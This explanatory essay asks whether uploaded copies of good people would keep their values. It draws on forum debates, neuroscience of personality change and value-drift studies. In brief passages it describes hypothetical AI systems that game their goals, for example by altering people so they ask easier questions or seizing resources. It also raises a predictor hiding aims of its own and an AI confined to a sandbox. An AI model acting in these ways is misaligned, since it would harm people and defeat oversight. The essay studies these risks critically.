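# Whether uploaded people would stay good, and how to test that a very capable person will not abuse power

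## What does it mean to upload a good person, and why has it been proposed?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology for copying a particular person's mind into a computer. A machine would scan the person's brain in fine detail, engineers would turn the scan into a model, and a computer would run the model. If this worked, the resulting software, called an upload (many writers say "emulation" or "em"), would think, remember and choose as the biological person, the original, would have done. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

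Some writers fear that machines far more intelligent than people will arrive before anyone knows how to give them decent aims. They suggest uploading trustworthy people first and letting the copies do research, govern, or make themselves more intelligent. A human mind already has human values, so nobody would have to program any. The plan depends on whether the person's decency would survive the copying and whatever came after it, and on whether anyone could tell beforehand that this person would handle great power well.

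### Scan, model, run

*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Hanson (1994), gives an early and clear account of how a person could be uploaded. Neuroscientists would first model each kind of small unit in the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) well enough to predict how its state changes as its neighbours act on it. They would then take one brain apart and record every unit, its current state and its connections. A computer running all those models together should respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the brain did.

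Uploading someone would not require understanding how the units produce a memory or a conscience. Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it is written in. McGill University's *Uploading humanity to a computer* repeats a similar comparison from the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who likens uploading to running Macintosh software on a PC.

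In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) sorts uploading methods by what happens to the original. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain and record it layer by layer, and the original dies. Gradual uploading would use tiny devices that each attach to one neuron, learn to imitate it and take its place, until nothing biological is left. Nondestructive uploading needs a scanner that can record every neuron and synapse from outside, and Chalmers did not expect one soon. The method matters for trust because only a nondestructive scan leaves the original alive and able to disagree with the copy.

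Chalmers thinks that a copy with the same causal organisation as a brain would have the same conscious states, but he is unsure whether it would be the same person. Both questions matter to anyone considering being scanned and to how others should treat the upload, but they matter much less to whether the upload is safe. If it chooses exactly as a trustworthy person would, other people can rely on it, whatever it experiences. The important thing for them is fidelity, which is how closely the upload reproduces the original's thinking, feeling and choices.

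### What an upload could do that a person cannot

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives two reasons why uploads might become very powerful, speed and copying. Speed comes from the hardware. Hanson calculates that, on fairly optimistic assumptions about future computers, a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could house a brain running about 260 times faster than ours on some 16 watts. Such an upload would do more than eight months of thinking in a day.

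Copying an upload means reading out its state and writing it into a second machine while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. A copy of a contract lawyer (Hanson's example) is already a contract lawyer when it starts running, so nobody has to pay for a childhood or law school. The number of uploads could therefore grow as fast as people could build and pay for the hardware.

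A stored copy is also a backup that an operator can start after an accident. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* describes societies without ageing or death, in which "digital resets" prevent certain changes.

Editing has the least precedent in human life. Anyone who can upload a mind can also alter it in the process. An upload might improve its own memory, remove a fear or weaken an inconvenient loyalty, and anyone else who controlled the computer could make the same changes. An uploaded good person would therefore be unusually powerful, but also unusually helpless if the wrong people controlled the computer. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* warns that digital people without legal protection could live under "scary levels of control". Hanson imagines pirates who steal one copy and torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves.

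### The exchange of September 2011

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, briefly discussed the idea of choosing good people for this purpose. On 28 September 2011, Wei Dai, a regular writer there, asked for backup plans in *Wanted* (Dai, 2011). Dai was worried about "seed AI", a simple program that could become powerful by improving its own design. Dai had argued earlier that uploading people or raising their intelligence was more promising than trying to build a "Friendly AI", a machine with benevolent aims from the start. Critics had replied that seed AI might be much easier than uploading, and that nobody might be able to restrain its builders.

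The best-known design for a Friendly AI at the time was coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, then act on that. Dai called this a terrible plan for an emergency because it involved so many hard problems of philosophy and engineering that it would probably be ready too late. Dai asked instead for a simple utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes for the machine to pursue) that a team could get right quickly and that would make a good future more likely.

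One commenter answered by proposing to confine the AI to a sandbox, a sealed simulated world, where it would only solve formally stated problems. The commenter would then use it to speed up uploading, perhaps by having it infer the fine structure of the commenter's own brain from webcam videos and MRI scans. The final stage was to "upload some good humans and let them FOOM" (forum slang for runaway self-improvement). The commenter was probably the forum member cousin_it, because the commenter describes the sandboxed solver as their own contribution, and cousin_it had defended the same device that spring in *The Friendly AI Game*, a thread in which people proposed aims for an AI and others argued against them.

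One respondent accepted everything in the proposal except the FOOM, in which the uploads would rapidly improve themselves. The respondent thought runaway uploads were potentially disastrous "for all the usual reasons" and suggested that the uploaded people work out how to make an AI safe, then let the AI do the self-improving. The proposer was happy with either plan and would leave the choice to the uploaded good humans.

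The proposal depends on the uploaded people being good, and one commenter asked whether they would stay good as uploads and what test could show that an ordinary, though very clever, human would. The commenter thought candidates would have to come from the small group of people who had been tempted to abuse power and had resisted, and could think of very few. The commenter also asked whose idea of "good" would apply, since the forum's own members had widely conflicting "personal utility functions" that they considered good but other members might consider bad. The whole idea seemed incredibly risky to the commenter. Elsewhere in the thread, a sarcastic critic included self-modifying emulations in a list of horrible ideas, because the altered mind would be the one deciding whether its alterations had gone too far. Others argued over whether one powerful agent would be safer than ten or a hundred.

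A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The gaps between the numbers show how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. Suppose three futures score 0, 6 and 10. A 50/50 gamble between the worst and the best scores their average, 5, so the agent would rather have the middle future for certain.

People fit this picture only roughly. Someone may prefer a job in the city to one on the coast, the coast to the mountains, and the mountains to the city, and no numbers assigned to the three jobs can match those preferences. People also answer differently when a question is reworded, and they often find out what they want only after getting something else. One participant in the 2011 thread observed that individuals are more coherent than groups but still not very coherent. The questioner's phrase is best read as shorthand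 for lasting differences in what people would choose if they could choose for everyone. A scan would copy the incoherence too, so it would not give anyone a simple formula to check.

### Why anyone would want to do it

The main argument for uploading good people is that the alternative, specifying safe goals for an AI, looks very hard. In *The Friendly AI Game*, nearly every proposal failed within a few lines. An AI whose goals concerned only one small region would use the rest of the universe to improve that region. An AI designed only to answer yes-or-no questions correctly might dismantle the solar system to build a bigger computer, or alter people so that they asked easier questions. Each of these goals leaves out something that any normal person would take for granted. An upload would take it for granted too, and for the same reasons, without anyone having to think of it in advance,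 since Hanson's point about porting applies to a person's conscience as well as their memory.

Defenders of uploading on the same forum also argued that people have thousands of years' experience of how humans behave and go wrong, and none with an alien design. They added that the brain is so tangled that an upload might struggle to improve itself quickly, which would give others time to react. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests that controlling an AI is probably easier for minds not too far below it in ability. If so, fast uploads would be better at controlling one than we would. But it also says that a second transition, from uploads to AI, might still follow, so uploading could postpone the problem without solving it.

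The reasons for interest in uploads have changed over the years. Hanson's 1994 essay was about economics. He expected uploads to appear once they were profitable, with no selection for virtue. He also expected competition among copies to bring back Darwinian pressure on values, favouring whatever values led uploads to make more uploads. This forecast is a problem for anyone who hopes that the first uploads' kindness will shape what follows. By 2011 the interest on LessWrong was in safety, and in the 2020s it narrowed to keeping AI under control. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a forum dialogue about a talk by the researcher who goes by davidad, starts from the idea that if we can "simply" run safety researchers faster, we need not slow AI down or make the researchers more productive. Its opening compares this with OpenAI's plan for an automated safety researcher. The key difference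 it identifies is that an upload that began as a human might come with a better guarantee of its aims than a language model does.

*Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* includes a Friendly AI researcher's argument that enhancing human intelligence has "real, difficult safety considerations" of its own, and that people had assumed without question that it was the easier and safer route. The inheritance argument shows, at most, that an upload starts out with a human being's values. Those values vary from person to person, and history has many examples of people who should not have been given power.

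### Three things "good" can mean

The person who made the proposal in 2011 did not say what made a human good, and "good" can refer to at least three qualities. The most familiar is kindness in ordinary life, such as keeping promises, helping neighbours and not bullying waiters. Friends and colleagues can vouch for this kindness because they have seen it.

It is harder to observe whether people restrain themselves when nobody can hold them accountable. Abuse of power means using power over others for one's own ends, or against their basic interests, when they cannot prevent it. Most kind people have never had the chance to do this on a large scale. Econlib's *Can We Pick Better Leaders?*, a column on the political scientist Brian Klaas, notes that all of us behave more judiciously when others are watching. A good reputation is based mostly on conduct that others could observe, so it is weaker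 evidence of how someone would act if nobody could observe or stop them.

Being good can also mean being right about what is valuable. A ruler may be gentle in private, take nothing for himself, and sincerely believe that everyone would be better off under his religion, or with no religion at all. His kindness and restraint do not show whether he is correct. The questioner who wanted people who had resisted temptation was asking for restraint. A record of resisting temptation would not answer the complaint about conflicting utility functions, which was about being right.

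### Five ways it could go wrong

The plan can fail at five points, and the chances of getting past each one multiply. If each chance were 90 per cent, given success at the earlier points, the whole plan would succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. These odds are only illustrative, but they show that a plan can have a large chance of failing even when each step looks fairly safe.

The copy may be flawed. Hanson expected most early copies to go crazy or attempt suicide because details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion would be slightly wrong. Such failures are easy to notice. A copy that worked well and talked like the original but cared slightly less about other people would be much more dangerous, and choosing a better person to scan would not prevent this.

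Even if an upload is an accurate copy of a good person, its values may change after the scan. It would live through centuries of subjective time in the company of its own duplicates, and it might be deliberately enhanced. Nothing like these conditions shaped the original person's character.

The person may never have been safe with power. In this case, even with a perfect scan and no drift, the upload does what the original would have done if given opportunities the original never had. Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that humans are not aligned with one another's interests to begin with. On this view, they are good at forming alliances among rough equals, but their moral instincts are poorly suited to a world in which some people are vastly more capable than others.

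The person may be good only by some people's standards. Their upload could then be faithful, stable and incorruptible, and still build a world that many of the people living in it would have refused.

A well-meaning upload could also make a catastrophic mistake. Critics on the forum pointed out that uploads trying to make AI safe might speed up the development of dangerous AI instead. A thousand copies of one careful researcher would also share that researcher's blind spots. Examining an upload's character would not catch these risks, because they don't come from a flaw in character.

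## Would the copy start with the original's values?

Suppose a machine has made a perfect copy of a kind woman. The upload has her memories, habits and affections, and each part of its simulated brain responds as the matching part of hers would. If it hears a stranger crying in its first minute, it will do what she would have done. It could be less kind only if the copy were imperfect, or if something in that minute would have made her less kind too. Defenders of uploading have used this argument in forum debates against the claim that uploads would lose their humanity immediately, and it is hard to fault on that narrow point.

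The usual reply is that the copy would start with the original's values but might not keep them. An upload running 260 times faster than a person (the speed in Hanson's calculation) would experience a little under two years in less than three days. If its kindness depended on fellow feeling, it might lose that kindness once ordinary people seemed slow and predictable.

The upload may also wake without a stomach or a heartbeat, which could change its values from the start. One participant in a debate about uploading argued that hunger, thirst and tiredness shape most of what people want, so a mind without them would want other things. Others answered that well-fed people rarely plan their lives around hunger, and that a patient who cannot eat normally is no less human. Engineers could simulate a body too, but they would need to know which bodily signals a person's character depends on.

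### What a fault in the brain can change

Nobody has run a flawed copy of a person, so the best evidence about such copies comes from living people whose brains have changed. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Some patients on these drugs develop impulse-control disorders, in which they gamble, overspend, gorge on sweets or become hypersexual (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021, *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, citing research by Weintraub and colleagues).

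*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found signs of the disorder in 15.4 per cent of 253 patients in Luxembourg who were taking dopamine agonists and in 6.9 per cent of 217 who were not. *Frequency of impulse control disorder in Parkinson's*, by the same group, reported that patients not taking the drugs had about the same rate as healthy people, which suggests that the drugs, not Parkinson's, are the cause.

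Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed 411 patients. About 45 per cent developed an impulse control disorder within five years, according to The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*. This is higher than the Luxembourg figure partly because it counts everyone affected at any time in the five years. The disorders were more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually cleared up after patients stopped the drugs.

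The person's earlier character also made a difference. In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, 12.7 per cent of 613 patients had such a disorder, against 1.6 per cent of 179 people without Parkinson's. Patients with impulsive or compulsive behaviour were more likely than other patients to have had similar problems before. Choosing carefully whom to upload might therefore give some protection against a faulty copy, but probably not much. A drug can turn a cautious person into a gambler without cutting any nerve fibres. Likewise, even if a scan recorded every connection correctly, the copy could still be a gambler if the engineers set the strength of one chemical signal wrongly.

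Frontotemporal dementia does far more damage, but in fairly specific places. Its behavioural variant damages regions at the front of the brain that normally hold back inappropriate behaviour. Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the notes of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "trespass". They found criminal behaviour that began during the illness in 64 of 171 patients with the behavioural variant (37.4 per cent), compared with 42 of 545 patients with Alzheimer's disease (7.7 per cent). Criminal behaviour was the first symptom in 14 per cent of patients with the behavioural variant and 2 per cent of those with Alzheimer's.

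"Criminal" is used broadly here to cover traffic offences, public urination and any breach of decorum that could lead to legal trouble. Only 6.4 per cent of the patients with the behavioural variant were violent, and about half of that violence was verbal. One woman kept visiting a stranger's property after being warned that she would be prosecuted. She also liked to empty bags of rubbish from a moving car.

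Patients like her often do fairly well on standard tests of memory and mental control, and some can say that what they did was wrong. An upload with similar damage might give excellent answers in an ethics interview and still steal.

The brain can also tolerate more interference than these cases suggest. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses into the brain, often to relieve the movement problems of Parkinson's. The usual targets lie close to circuits involved in emotion and self-restraint. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) mentions patients who became hypersexual or more apathetic, but also describes a continuing dispute about whether the treatment changes personality. Wilt and colleagues reviewed the research and found little evidence that personality traits changed, though most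 of the studies were too small to detect moderate changes and only one had assigned patients to treatment at random.

*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which patients named, before surgery, the three characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and their carers rated those characteristics then and again six months after the operation. At the second rating, 23 of 49 patients rated at least one characteristic markedly higher than before, and four rated at least one markedly lower. No patient reported a marked loss of kindness, love or generosity, although one carer did.

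*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* found the opposite pattern in 17 stimulation patients. Twelve said they had become less extraverted and eleven less conscientious, and 14 of their relatives saw more neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. But the patients and relatives were answering from memory, typically about four years after treatment began, and the disease had progressed in that time. Merner and colleagues provide better evidence because they collected ratings before and after surgery, although they had no untreated patients for comparison.

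The size of a fault therefore does not reliably predict its effect on conduct. A change in one chemical signal can alter a person's behaviour badly, while electrical pulses a few millimetres from the circuits for emotion may not affect their kindness. Nobody has identified all the details that a conscience depends on.

### How much of a brain anyone can copy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs by any means that works, while an emulation reproduces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The difference matters most in situations that nobody has tested, where there is no particular reason to expect a simulation to keep behaving like the person.

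The most complete work is on the fruit fly. In 2024 scientists finished a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, in *A connectomics milestone*. Such a map, called a connectome, shows which neurons touch each other and how many times. It does not show how strong the signal is at each contact or how learning changes it, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explains in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026).

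Philip Shiu and colleagues had to add missing details to turn the female fly's map into a working model. They treated each neuron as a simple unit that collects incoming current, fires at a threshold and resets. They gave every neuron the same threshold and estimated the strength of each connection from its number of synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread in a few steps to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis. Real flies also extend the proboscis when they touch something sweet. The researchers then used light to activate the corresponding cells in living flies, and found that some of the model's predictions were right and others were wrong.

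In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate. Its brain model was based on Shiu's. The Decoder reported at the time that Eon had not released the new part, which linked the brain model to the simulated body. Without it, outsiders could not easily check how much of the behaviour came from the fly's measured wiring and how much from the engineers. Shiu owns equity in Eon and co-wrote the 2025 report, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose.

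Work on mice is at a much earlier stage. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. A simulation on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku covers nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. The simulation was built from databases of cell types and connections, so it represents mouse cortex in general rather than one mouse's cortex. The same method applied to people would produce a generic human brain, so it couldn't be used to upload one carefully chosen person.

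For humans, the largest sample at this level of detail is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. People had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells when the 2025 report appeared. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that full fly and zebrafish emulations will take three to eight years and a human one a few decades. Stanford plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists would first spend five years collecting the data, and that some people doubt the project is feasible or useful.

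None of this work has reproduced anything much like a value. The model fly's response to sugar probably comes closest, but it is more like a reflex than a preference. People show their values by what they will give up for them, and those values depend heavily on learning, which a connectome does not capture. Zanichelli and colleagues excluded the preservation of personality from their report. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an optimistic essay about human emulation, concedes that nobody yet understands how the firing of neurons relates to personality.

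Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation requires nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, varied cell types and realistic timing. The requirements in their summary do not include neuromodulation, the kind of chemical signalling that involves dopamine, and most current models largely omit it. A model could therefore meet the standard but lack the system that the Parkinson's drugs disturbed. Zanichelli and colleagues do warn that meeting their minimum would not make an emulation faithful.

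### Copying a person's answers instead

Language models offer a simpler way to imitate someone, which is to copy what the person says instead of copying the brain. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used each interview to build an AI agent to answer questions as that person would. They compared the agents' answers with the participants' own answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' backgrounds and opinions. The agents matched the participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains.

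Suppose a woman who answers the same questions twice agrees with herself 80 per cent of the time, and her copy agrees with her 68 per cent of the time. The copy's normalised score is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85, even though it gets almost a third of her answers wrong. Much of its accuracy can be matched using demographic facts alone. Agents that had only those facts scored about 0.70, which in this example means 56 per cent raw agreement, so two hours of interview added 12 percentage points.

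Accuracy also varied widely between questions, which the average does not show. In Park and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), agents running on GPT-4o matched 89 per cent of participants' answers about why they had not lived with both parents at 16, but 33 per cent of answers about government spending on space exploration (0.45 after normalising).

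A score like this is very weak evidence of how a copy would make rare, high-stakes choices. If one question in 200 were about whether the woman would seize power in a crisis, a copy that got it wrong would lose half a percentage point of raw agreement. Her own answer might also be unreliable, since she has probably never faced the choice.

The 2024 result is still the benchmark. In August 2026, *Identity from the Outside* described it as the strongest evidence on how closely a replica matches its target, but noted that nobody had asked people close to the participants to judge the agents or followed the agents over time. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (November 2026) cites the same 85 per cent for agents based on interviews. Its own system, which uses no interviews, correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time. A model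 can evidently do well on opinion surveys without modelling any particular person.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If a user asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make up a memory of it. A true emulation would either remember the event or say that it could not.

A program that imitates a person well might also have aims of its own. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth discusses a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such a program to an alien actress. Working out the probability of everything a person might do is harder than behaving as that person would, so training a program to predict someone could produce a mind that is smarter than they are and quite unlike them inside. Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks engineers could avoid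 the problem, although nobody has shown that the proposed method would work. They would give the program recordings from the person's brain, which would make prediction much easier, and train it from scratch so that it did not start out far more capable than the person.

### When the original and the copy both say "me"

Even a perfect copy could come into conflict with the original, because some values refer to the person who holds them. Philosophers call these values indexical. Before her scan, a woman wants to be safe, to keep her house and to grow old with her husband. If she survives the scan, she and the upload will both want these things, but there is only one house and one husband. If a rescuer could save only one of them, and each put her own survival first, they would disagree about whom to save. Better scanning would not prevent this, because the disagreement results from the copy's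 accuracy. Their shared wish that nobody should starve would not cause a conflict, because both want the same outcome.

Indexical values could also undermine agreements. Before her scan, a volunteer might agree to let engineers delete the upload after a year's work, because she expects to go on living herself. The upload will remember consenting but may now object, because it is the one who would die.

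Wyeth gives the example of wanting to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems oneself, rather than just wanting someone to solve them. An upload can inherit this wish only by "re-centering" it, so that "I" refers to the upload. Wyeth thinks that this can fail in people with highly indexical values. A completely selfless altruist may have the opposite problem, because her upload would share her aims, but so might the uploads of her like-minded friends. Choosing altruists should therefore reduce the conflict between original and copy, but it probably would not end the conflict, because even very committed altruists usually care a little extra about themselves and the people close to them.

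Wyeth distinguishes two claims about how far people could trust their uploads. Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. If such an upload gained supreme power, it would guard the original carefully and would not want any successor to harm her. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that an upload can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even to the point of acting purely on the wishes the original had before the scan. Wyeth is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is roughly true of some people but not all.

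Wyeth's reasons are mostly introspective. Wyeth cares about future versions of Wyeth roughly equally whether they run on a brain or a computer, and expects this to remain almost as true after the two split. Wyeth predicts that the upload would feel sentimental about the original, the original would want the upload to do well, and both would want to protect the same family and friends. This is one person's prediction about feelings that nobody has ever had. Wyeth has never seen a solid argument against the weak claim and does not defend it further.

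The weak claim also concerns only how an upload treats its original, so a tyrant's upload could satisfy it by being devoted to the tyrant. One commenter objected that a flawless upload of an amoral chief executive would endanger everyone else. Wyeth replied that the plan was to upload more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the others could band together against the bad ones. That reply relies on the other uploads' power instead of on any one upload being good.

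Wyeth concedes that an upload's alignment with its original may decay, and suspects that in most circumstances it would eventually break down, leaving an upload that cared about its original only a little, or perhaps not at all. Torture could turn nearly any upload against its original, and running one 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane. Even a well-treated upload would tend to drift away from the original's state of mind, and it would have to keep studying her just to know what she wanted.

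## Would its values last through a long and unfamiliar life?

An upload that woke with the original person's values would still have to keep them, possibly for a very long time. A copy running 1,000 times faster than a person would live through 1,000 years in one calendar year. Nobody has lived much past 120, so all the evidence about whether character lasts comes from far shorter lives, and from people who lived at the same speed as everyone around them.

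### How much people change in an ordinary life

Psychologists measure how stable a trait is by testing the same group twice and correlating the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank, and 0 if the first ranking doesn't help predict the second. It would also be 1 if everyone became crueller by the same amount, so the group's average matters too.

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 such correlations from 152 studies. Over a gap of 6.7 years, the typical correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A larger update, *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022), found little sign that stability increased after age 25. No study has found perfect stability at any age.

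Values, meaning what people think is important in life, are closer to what an uploader would care about. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020. The average correlation for a value was 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full 12 years. Over the full period, the correlation for benevolence, or caring about the people close to you, was 0.45. The value people placed on power had the lowest correlation, 0.38, but it was also the noisiest from one survey to the next. Allowing for that noise, it was about as stable as benevolence.

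Age made a large difference. For benevolence, the 12-year correlation was 0.49 among baby boomers and 0.25 among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study. A kind 20-year-old may be riskier to scan than an equally kind 50-year-old.

The direction of change is more encouraging. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used an 18-year study of highly educated German peace activists and a national survey covering 26 years. In both groups, values kept changing until about age 40. On average, people became more concerned for others and less interested in success and status. But an upload might not change in the same way. Smallenbroek and colleagues think that influences such as parenthood, migration and an ageing body may change people's values, and an upload might experience none of these.

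The evidence on adult values is limited. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only two earlier studies that took a true lifespan approach to the subject, the Dutch and German ones just described.

### People who meant to stay good

Some of the closest human parallels to the proposed candidates are in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* (Savoie, 2018) reported that about half of a group of committed altruists had drifted within five years. Seven of the 16 most dedicated had drifted, although most of the seven had become less involved without leaving the movement. Most of those Savoie spoke to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. No single cause stood out, but many had moved from university to work, changed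 cities, married or had children.

Later figures were lower. *More empirical data on value drift* (Todd, 2020) counted people as having dropped out if they had stopped engaging with the movement and had also left the kinds of work it considers most useful. Its new samples suggested that highly engaged members dropped out less often than earlier estimates had implied. One forum user pooled several surveys and estimated a dropout rate of about 23 per cent over five years. The 90 per cent interval was 5 to 41 per cent, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion about how loyal altruists are.

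Dropping out is also a poor measure of values. A woman who has a baby and gives less to charity may care about strangers as much as before, and someone can leave a movement because its ideas no longer seem right. Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members for *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, and most reported no significant drift. Those who did often mentioned burnout, competing values and losing touch with the community.

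*A qualitative analysis of value drift in EA* (Jurczyk, 2020) found that members of the effective altruism movement thought drift was likely in people generally, less likely within the movement and least likely in themselves. They can't all be right about that, so a candidate for uploading who sincerely promised never to change would be giving very weak evidence that their values would last.

### Drift with and without an anchor

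Whether this adds up to a disaster over 1,000 years depends on how values drift. Suppose that people's values in one year correlate 0.98 with their values the year before, and that nothing pulls anyone back towards their original values. The correlation with those original values after *t* years is then 0.98ᵗ, which falls to 0.36 after 50 years and to almost nothing after 1,000.

That rate is realistic. In the Dutch study, even surveys a year apart correlated at only about 0.54, so most of the shortfall from 1 must be noise in people's answers and not real change. Noise should lower the short-gap and long-gap correlations about equally, so dividing the long-gap correlation (0.44) by the one for neighbouring surveys (0.53) removes most of it and gives 0.83. Neighbouring surveys were two years apart on average, so 0.83 reflects the change over ten extra years, or about 0.98 a year. For personality,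 *Personality over time* (2021) reworked some small early studies and found faster change, at 0.96 a year, which leaves about 0.65 after ten years. It warns that assuming a constant rate may make people look less stable than they are.

People might instead drift around a fixed point. A naturally warm man might turn bitter after a divorce and recover his warmth a few years later. If a share *a* of the differences between people is permanent, and the rest has a yearly correlation of *s*, the correlation after *t* years is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*ᵗ, which can never fall below *a*.

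The table compares three cases, all with a yearly correlation of about 0.98. In the second, half of the differences between people are permanent and the other half drift, with a yearly correlation of 0.96. The third is the same except that the "permanent" half also drifts very slowly, with a yearly correlation of 0.999. The numbers are illustrative.

| Years | No anchor | Fixed anchor | Slowly moving anchor |
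|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

If engineers scan someone kinder than about 98 per cent of people and the upload's values have no anchor, the best guess is that it would be kinder than about three quarters of people after 50 years. After 1,000 years it would be average, and choosing a kind person would no longer make a difference. With a fixed anchor, the best guess is that it would still be kinder than about 84 per cent of people after 1,000 years. Both estimates assume that the upload stays within the normal human range, and nobody has shown that a mind living under such strange conditions would.

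The best evidence favours some kind of stable influence that limits how far personality drifts. In *Patterns of Continuity*, Fraley and Roberts (2005) used data from 124 groups of people to see how correlations changed as the gap between tests grew. For neuroticism, the correlations between infancy and later ages fell quickly and then levelled off at about 0.2 to 0.3. A model that included a constant influence on each person fit this pattern better than one that didn't, with a typical error of 0.19 rather than 0.25. Most of their data came from people under 30. In *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, Anusic and Schimmack (2016) used a different model and attributed 83 per cent of the reliable differences in personality to stable influences.

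Longer studies suggest that 83 per cent is too high for a lifetime. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) reports that Harvard alumni's scores on three traits at about age 22 correlated with their scores at about 67 by 0.19 to 0.38. Correcting for the measurement error that Fraley and Roberts found to be typical would raise the correlations only to about 0.26 to 0.53.

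Harris and colleagues covered an even longer gap. Teachers had rated 1,208 Scottish children at about 14, and 174 of them took part again at 77. In a simple comparison, none of the six characteristics the teachers had rated was significantly stable, and neither was a combined measure of dependability. But each rating was a single mark out of five, and different people did the ratings at 77. A more careful analysis did find that steadiness of mood had lasted. The study also started in adolescence, before character has settled, so it may understate how stable somebody scanned in middle age would be.

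None of this can settle what happens over 1,000 years. Fraley and Roberts show that researchers need at least three measurements, and preferably many more, to distinguish the models. Even perfect data from a human lifetime would probably not reveal a slowly moving anchor, which in the table differs from a fixed one by only 0.02 after 50 years but by 0.32 after 1,000.

Fraley and Roberts suggest genes or a stable environment (the same parents, partner and expectations) as possible anchors, and their model makes the same predictions either way. An upload might lose both. Genes keep acting on a living brain, but they would affect an upload only if engineers had simulated their effects. If the anchor is a marriage, a job and a town where everyone knows you, uploading could suddenly remove it.

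### Judgement outside familiar territory

An upload could also keep its original values and find that they gave no sensible guidance in its new life. Wei Dai, whose request for backup plans prompted the 2011 exchange, later made this argument about people in general in forum posts about AI safety.

Machine-learning systems often fail after a distributional shift, a move into situations unlike those they learned from. A program trained on photographs of cows in green fields may miss a cow on a beach. Such programs also have adversarial examples, inputs that they get badly wrong and that are often found by deliberate search. Dai could see no reason why human values should be free of the same problems. He had thought of human misjudgements as something like software bugs that show up in rare cases, but the comparison with machine learning suggested that people behave sensibly only in a small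 range of possible situations, with unclear limits, and badly outside it.

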